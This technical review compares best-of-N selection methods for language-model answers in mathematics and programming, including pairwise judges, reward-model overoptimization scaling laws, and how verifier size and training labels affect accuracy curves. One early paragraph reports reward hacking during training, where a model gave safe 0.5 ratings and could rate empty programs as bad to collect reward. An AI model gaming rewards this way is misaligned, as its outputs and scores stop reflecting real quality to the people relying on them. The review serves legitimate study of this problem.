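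*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes another model that takes exactly two responses at a time. It selects from larger sets through a knockout tournament or a league with Elo ratings. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) extends GenSelect by training small reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Selection suits reinforcement learning because the researchers can grade every candidate in advance. If the model combined several solutions into a new one, they would have to grade each new answer during training.

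Singh and colleagues simultaneously trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to compare them. For each problem, the model writes several programs, tests show which are correct, and the model then rates pairs of them. It earns a reward only for ratings within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that threshold, the model learned to give everything a safe rating near 0.5. The researchers also left out pairs in which both programs were wrong, because the model could otherwise earn rewards by writing empty programs and rating them as bad. Since the pairs come from the model's latest programs, it learns to judge the mistakes it currently makes.

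With 16 candidates, this model reached 53.9% on an earlier set of 279 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 47.4% for a model trained in the same way to rate programs separately. Its lead was 6.8 points on the newer LiveCodeBench set and 7.3 on CodeContests. Training on pairs also improved the programs themselves, so better selection doesn't explain the whole lead. On CodeContests, the pair-trained model was about 6 points ahead with a single sample, which could account for most of its lead there.

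*Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) also uses comparisons to improve a generator. It trains a programming model to judge sets of its own programs. The aim is for one attempt by the trained model to be nearly as accurate as the original model's choice from many.

### More candidates mean many more pairs

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that when every candidate is compared with every other, the one with the most wins is correct if the judge always prefers a correct candidate to an incorrect one. If there are B incorrect candidates, each correct one beats all of them and has at least B wins. An incorrect candidate can beat only the other incorrect ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins.

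This guarantee becomes harder to satisfy as N grows. If 30% of solutions are correct, 64 candidates form about 855 pairs of a correct and a wrong solution, and 1,024 form about 220,000. A league can still select a correct solution when many pairs are misjudged, provided that the errors are spread across different wrong solutions and don't all favour the same one. With comparison, a decline therefore depends on pairwise judgements instead of scores. It becomes a risk if the generator writes wrong solutions that consistently beat correct ones, and the risk depends on how often it does so.

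A judge can catch some errors when comparing two solutions that it would miss when looking at only one, so comparison may well make undetected errors rarer. But the tournaments with reported curves stop at 64 candidates, and most of the controlled tests use 8 or 16, so these experiments don't show whether comparison prevents the declines that rare mistakes cause with more candidates.

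## Do verifier size and training data explain which curves rise?

Verifier size and training data both matter, but the evidence is stronger for training data. In at least one experiment with right and wrong answers, changing only the training labels turned a falling curve into a rising one. The best evidence on size comes from an experiment that graded responses by preference. Its formula suggests that a slightly better verifier can delay a decline far beyond the sample counts in most experiments. Many other comparisons change several things at once or stop at eight samples, so they can't explain why one curve rises and another falls.

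### A formula for best-of-N from 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the size and training data of reward models to see when more samples stopped helping. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth.

The gold model compared pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict which response it would rank higher. The smaller models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 90,000 comparisons. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model then generated N responses to each instruction, a smaller reward model selected one, and the gold model scored that response.

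The paper includes the responses that a reward model with only 12 million parameters selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
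| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model's score keeps rising while the gold score fluctuates. The gold score isn't a perfect standard either, since it ranks the pothole above the sponge.

Averaged over many instructions, the gold score rose smoothly with N and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with

R(d) = d(α − βd).

R is the improvement in gold score over a single sample. The coefficient α sets how fast the curve rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected responses is from what the generator normally writes. For best-of-N,

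KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

where log is the natural logarithm. The verifier doesn't appear in this formula because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If there are no ties, the winner's percentile u has density Nu^(N−1), compared with 1 for a random response. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners.

The researchers chose the formula for R using results with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on results with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well.

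Enlarging the reward model while keeping the training data fixed made β fall smoothly. Adding data while keeping the model at 12 million parameters improved gold scores and weakened the decline. Each factor alone therefore affected a curve that rises and then falls. The added data had to be new. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the error measure at 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 of guessing, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655.

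Gaussian errors that don't depend on quality would slow the rise without reversing it, as in the model that Gui and colleagues studied. If such errors varied as much as true quality does, half of every gain in score would be a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues therefore guessed that the decline comes mainly from a different kind of error, which arises because selection favours responses unlike those in the training data. If so, a larger reward model has a smaller β because it scores unfamiliar responses more accurately.

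### How a slightly better verifier can hide its peak

The formula has its peak at d = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives the first expression as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Because d grows very slowly with N, a small change in α or β moves the peak a long way. At 400 samples, where Cobbe and colleagues' verifier peaked in 2021, d is about 2.23. At 1,860 samples, the largest number in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, it is about 2.56. So d grows by only 14% while the number of samples more than quadruples.

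Suppose that a verifier peaks at 400 samples, and that we then lower β without changing α:

| Reduction in β | d at the peak | N at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23 | 400 |
| 10% | 2.48 | about 1,290 |
| 12.5% | 2.55 | about 1,850 |
| 20% | 2.79 | about 6,650 |
| 50% | 4.47 | about 1.3 billion |

If β were 20% lower, an experiment that stopped at 1,860 samples would show only a rise, although the curve would peak later. Even the original verifier would show little decline by then, with 98% of its best improvement remaining, because its curve is so flat near the peak.

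A modest improvement in the verifier could therefore explain why one curve peaks at 400 samples while another is still rising at 1,860. But we can't use fits of this formula to determine whether a particular verifier's selection accuracy will eventually decline, because the formula has a peak whenever β is positive.

The calculation is also only an analogy for right and wrong answers. R can fall without limit, but accuracy can't drop below zero. Accuracy can also rise towards a ceiling and level off, as it did with the invented verifier A, and no positive β produces that shape. Gao and colleagues warned that results from their artificial setting might not carry over to real judgements, partly because different reward models tend to make similar errors.

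Their companion formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted newer training methods that use no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Those methods don't select among samples, so the result doesn't test the best-of-N formula.

### Verifier size with right and wrong answers

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test of size on mathematics problems. They trained verifiers with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters on the same easy problems and used each with generators of both sizes. These are the results at the right-hand end of their curves, which appears to be N = 1,024:

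| Generator | Verifier | Best-of-N | Weighted voting | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 36.7% | 42.7% | 37.1% |
| 7B | 34B | 44.3% | 46.3% | 37.1% |
| 34B | 7B | 43.0% | 50.7% | 46.5% |
| 34B | 34B | 46.3% | 52.5% | 46.5% |

The larger verifier picked a correct solution for about 38 more of the 500 problems with the small generator and about 17 more with the large one. The effect of size on the shape of the curves was less clear. With the small generator, the larger verifier's accuracy was still rising at the end, from 43.6% to 44.3% between the last two plotted values, while the smaller one's was almost flat. With the large generator, both had levelled off. Neither verifier's accuracy declined substantially overall, so the experiment can't show whether a larger verifier would have prevented a decline.

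Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, compared seven sizes of step-level verifier built on Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. As the verifiers grew, accuracy on mathematics improved quickly at first and then more slowly. This was plotted against verifier size, so the plot doesn't show whether accuracy keeps rising over more samples with larger verifiers.

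In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter generator scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter verifier from the same series. On AIME 2024, it solved 10 of the 30 problems with the smaller verifier and 11 with the larger one. Each score is the best from several ways of using the verifier, including best-of-N, so these results don't show how verifier size changes a best-of-N curve.

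A larger verifier doesn't guarantee a rising curve. In the experiments on conditional reward modelling, the ranking-based verifier PQM gained accuracy between 8 and 128 samples with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model but lost accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama one, using the same training data and generator. The two base models come from different families, so size may not have caused the decline.

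The verifier whose accuracy rose in 2023 was larger than the one whose accuracy declined in 2021, but we also can't tell from these two papers whether size caused the difference. Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier had 6 billion parameters, and Lightman and colleagues built theirs on GPT-4. But the problems, the generator and the labels were different too, and Lightman and colleagues trained specifically on convincing wrong answers. Their outcome-supervised verifier had the same base model as their step-level one, yet its accuracy still fell slightly on the easiest problems.

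### Labels from people and from models

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of step labels: the human labels in PRM800K, labels based on completions as in Math-Shepherd, and labels from a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that judged each step directly.

They had the resulting verifiers choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. They also tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark:

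| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Completions, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Completions, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The verifier trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors but came third at selecting solutions. All four verifiers did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%, although coverage was 74.7%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues think best-of-N scores can overstate the quality of a verifier that accepts flawed solutions with correct answers.

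The comparison puts human labels at a disadvantage. An OpenAI model wrote the solutions in PRM800K, all to MATH problems, while Qwen models wrote the 860,000 new ones. A Qwen model also generated the test solutions, so the verifiers trained on the new data had seen more similar solutions. Only the two sets of 860,000 contain the same solutions with different labels, and the best-of-8 accuracy of the verifiers trained on them differed by 0.6 points.

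These results also don't include a curve, and eight samples are too few to expose rare mistakes. Two sets of labels could therefore give almost the same accuracy with eight samples but very different accuracy at N = 1,000.

Chen, Wang and colleagues varied N. They took 400,000 examples from each of PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and a filtered combination of the two, which kept only steps on which several language models agreed about the location of the error. The filtered set gave the highest accuracy across the values of N, and they report that accuracy improved as N grew. The choice of data evidently raised accuracy, but accuracy did not decline with N, so the comparison doesn't show whether better data can reverse a decline. The sets also contained different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

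Zhang, Shan and colleagues' experiment on conditional reward modelling shows the clearest change of direction. They varied only how many wrong training solutions had their first error labelled. As the number of samples grew from 8 to 128, accuracy fell with none of these labels and rose with all of them. This is direct evidence that the number of training labels can determine whether a curve rises, though the experiment didn't compare human labels with automatic ones.

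### Cleaner labels and the highest scores

Better labels should matter most at large N if they make the highest scores more reliable. Liu and colleagues' comparison of two step-level verifiers, Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, suggests that they do. Both verifiers started from the same base model, so they have the same size and the same initial knowledge of mathematics, but their developers trained them on different data.

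Liu and colleagues used each verifier on MATH-500, both to pick the single highest-scoring solution and for weighted voting. They tried three ways of turning step scores into a score for the whole solution:

| Score for a solution | Skywork: highest score | Skywork: weighted voting | Qwen: highest score | Qwen: weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest step score | 83.0% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
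| Last step score | 84.4% | 87.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Average step score | 85.8% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 87.6% |

With the Skywork verifier, relying on the highest score lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 3.6 points, or up to 18 problems. With the Qwen verifier, it made almost no difference. Cobbe and colleagues' results also showed a need for voting among the top solutions, but Lightman and colleagues' did not.

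Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training labels. *SCAN* (2025) also notes that labels based on completions are noisy. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the Qwen verifier, had a language model check their labels and kept only solutions for which the model and the completions agreed on where the error was. This removed wrong steps labelled as good. In one of their tests, the filtering left about 40% of the data, and the resulting verifier found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

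The explanation is plausible and concerns the right part of the score range. But the two verifiers came from different developers, who may have used different amounts of data and different training settings. The candidate sets also differed, since majority voting scored 86.8% on one and 87.6% on the other. The table gives only one result per method, so it doesn't show whether the Skywork verifier's accuracy falls as samples are added.

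### Solutions from an unfamiliar generator

Lightman and colleagues' verifier judged solutions from the same generator that had produced its training solutions, which could explain why its accuracy kept rising. An unfamiliar generator may make mistakes that a verifier scores very highly, and these will appear as more solutions are sampled.

Liu and colleagues tested seven step-level verifiers, mostly with generators that had not written the verifiers' training data. They used 4 to 256 samples in most experiments. Besides best-of-N, they tried methods such as beam search, in which the verifier repeatedly chooses which partial solutions to continue.

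With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, search improved substantially with more samples when it used the Skywork or Qwen verifiers. Search did poorly, sometimes worse than majority voting, with the Math-Shepherd verifier and two verifiers from the RLHFlow project. Best-of-N usually worked better than search with these weaker verifiers. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unreliable verifier does more damage when search uses it to choose every step.

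None of the verifiers had trained on solutions from Llama-3.1, yet some worked well with it, so an unfamiliar generator can't be the whole explanation for this split. The two RLHFlow verifiers were among the weaker ones even though their base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The verifiers also differed in size, base model and label quality, any of which could have caused the split.

Liu and colleagues also published mistakes by individual verifiers. One problem was to find DE in a triangle DEF with a right angle at E, sin D = 0.7 and EF = 7. The solution treated DE as the hypotenuse and answered 10 instead of √51, but the verifier gave every step at least 0.90 and the final answer 0.99. On another problem, a correct simplification of √242 to 11√2 ended with a score of 0.46. The same types of mistake appeared on both AIME, which was new to the verifiers, and MATH, which wasn't, so familiarity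 with the problems didn't prevent them.

The two RLHFlow verifiers are the closest thing to a controlled test. They share a base model, but one was trained on solutions from a Mistral model and the other on solutions from a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek solutions were longer, averaging 333 tokens instead of 237. With the same number of samples, search guided by the verifier trained on longer solutions generated nearly twice as many tokens as search guided by the other.

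In one example, the task was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The verifier trained on Mistral's solutions led the search to a short solution with the answer 660, which is wrong because it contains the digit 6. The other verifier led the search to a longer solution with the correct answer, 2220. Both verifiers gave the final line a score of 0.81.

This shows that training solutions can affect which responses a verifier prefers. But Liu and colleagues describe both verifiers as poor at guiding search and don't report that changing the training solutions reversed a curve. They also had no verifier trained on Llama-3.1's own solutions for comparison. For now, the link between a generator familiar from training and a rising curve is a correlation across papers.

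### From easy problems to hard ones

Unfamiliar problems did not seem to cause the same trouble as unfamiliar generators in Sun and colleagues' tests. Their verifiers had never trained on the two hardest levels of MATH, but with the 34-billion-parameter verifier and generator, best-of-N accuracy on those levels was still rising at the end of the curve, with last three plotted values of 26.2%, 26.7% and 27.0%. On the easy levels, accuracy slipped from 68.2% to 68.0% and then 67.4%.

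Accuracy fell slightly on the kind of problem the verifier had trained on and rose on the kind it hadn't. These changes nearly cancel out, so they aren't visible in the overall accuracy of 46.3%. Each amounts to only about two problems and could be chance, but the pattern fits the declines on easy problems in the OpenAI experiments.

The same verifier was still improving on the easy problems when it chose among solutions from the 7-billion-parameter generator, where its last three values were 62.7%, 63.5% and 64.4%. Changing the generator changed the direction of the curve, which supports the earlier point that weaker generators tend to produce longer rises.

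Sun and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in programming. They trained an outcome-supervised verifier on introductory problems from the APPS benchmark and used it on harder ones. Both the generator and the verifier were 34-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama.

| Problems | Number tested | Solved with 1 sample | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 100 | 21 | 24 | 30 |
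| Interview | 300 | 10 | 26 | 32 |
| Competition | 100 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Accuracy rose at every level, although the verifier had never trained on interview or competition problems. A verifier therefore doesn't need to train on hard problems for its accuracy on them to rise with more samples, at least up to 16 samples in programming and about 1,000 in mathematics. These curves come from verifiers trained on easy problems, so they don't show what training on hard problems would have added.

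### From mathematics to code

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared two verifiers for choosing between programs, one trained on mathematics and the other on programming solutions. Both started from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and chose among eight programs per problem, or four when the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the programs.

| Generator | Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
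|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | One sample | 81.1% | 72.2% | 14.2% | 49.0% |
| | Mathematics verifier | 86.0% | 77.3% | 22.6% | 54.2% |
| | Code verifier | 84.2% | 78.6% | 18.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | One sample | 82.9% | 77.0% | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| | Mathematics verifier | 91.5% | 78.8% | 30.3% | 60.1% |
| | Code verifier | 89.0% | 78.4% | 29.7% | 60.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | One sample | 84.8% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 54.3% |
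| | Mathematics verifier | 89.6% | 76.2% | 41.9% | 54.2% |
| | Code verifier | 86.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% | 53.1% |

The mathematics verifier did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. It evidently learned something about reasoning that also applies to programs. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues note that it tended to give high scores to solutions in which the model reconsiders its work.

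The code verifier's training labels may have been worse than the mathematics verifier's, so this result doesn't show that mathematics is better training for judging code. The mathematics verifier learned from the filtered combination of PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, whose labels came partly from people. Language models both wrote and labelled the solutions used to train the code verifier.

With QwQ on BigCodeBench, using either verifier to choose among four candidates was less accurate than taking a single sample, by 0.1 and 1.2 points. The comparison uses only one N per generator, so it can't show where each curve turns. Hou, Du and colleagues did see accuracy decline on LiveCodeBench as N grew, but they had no code verifier with step labels for comparison.
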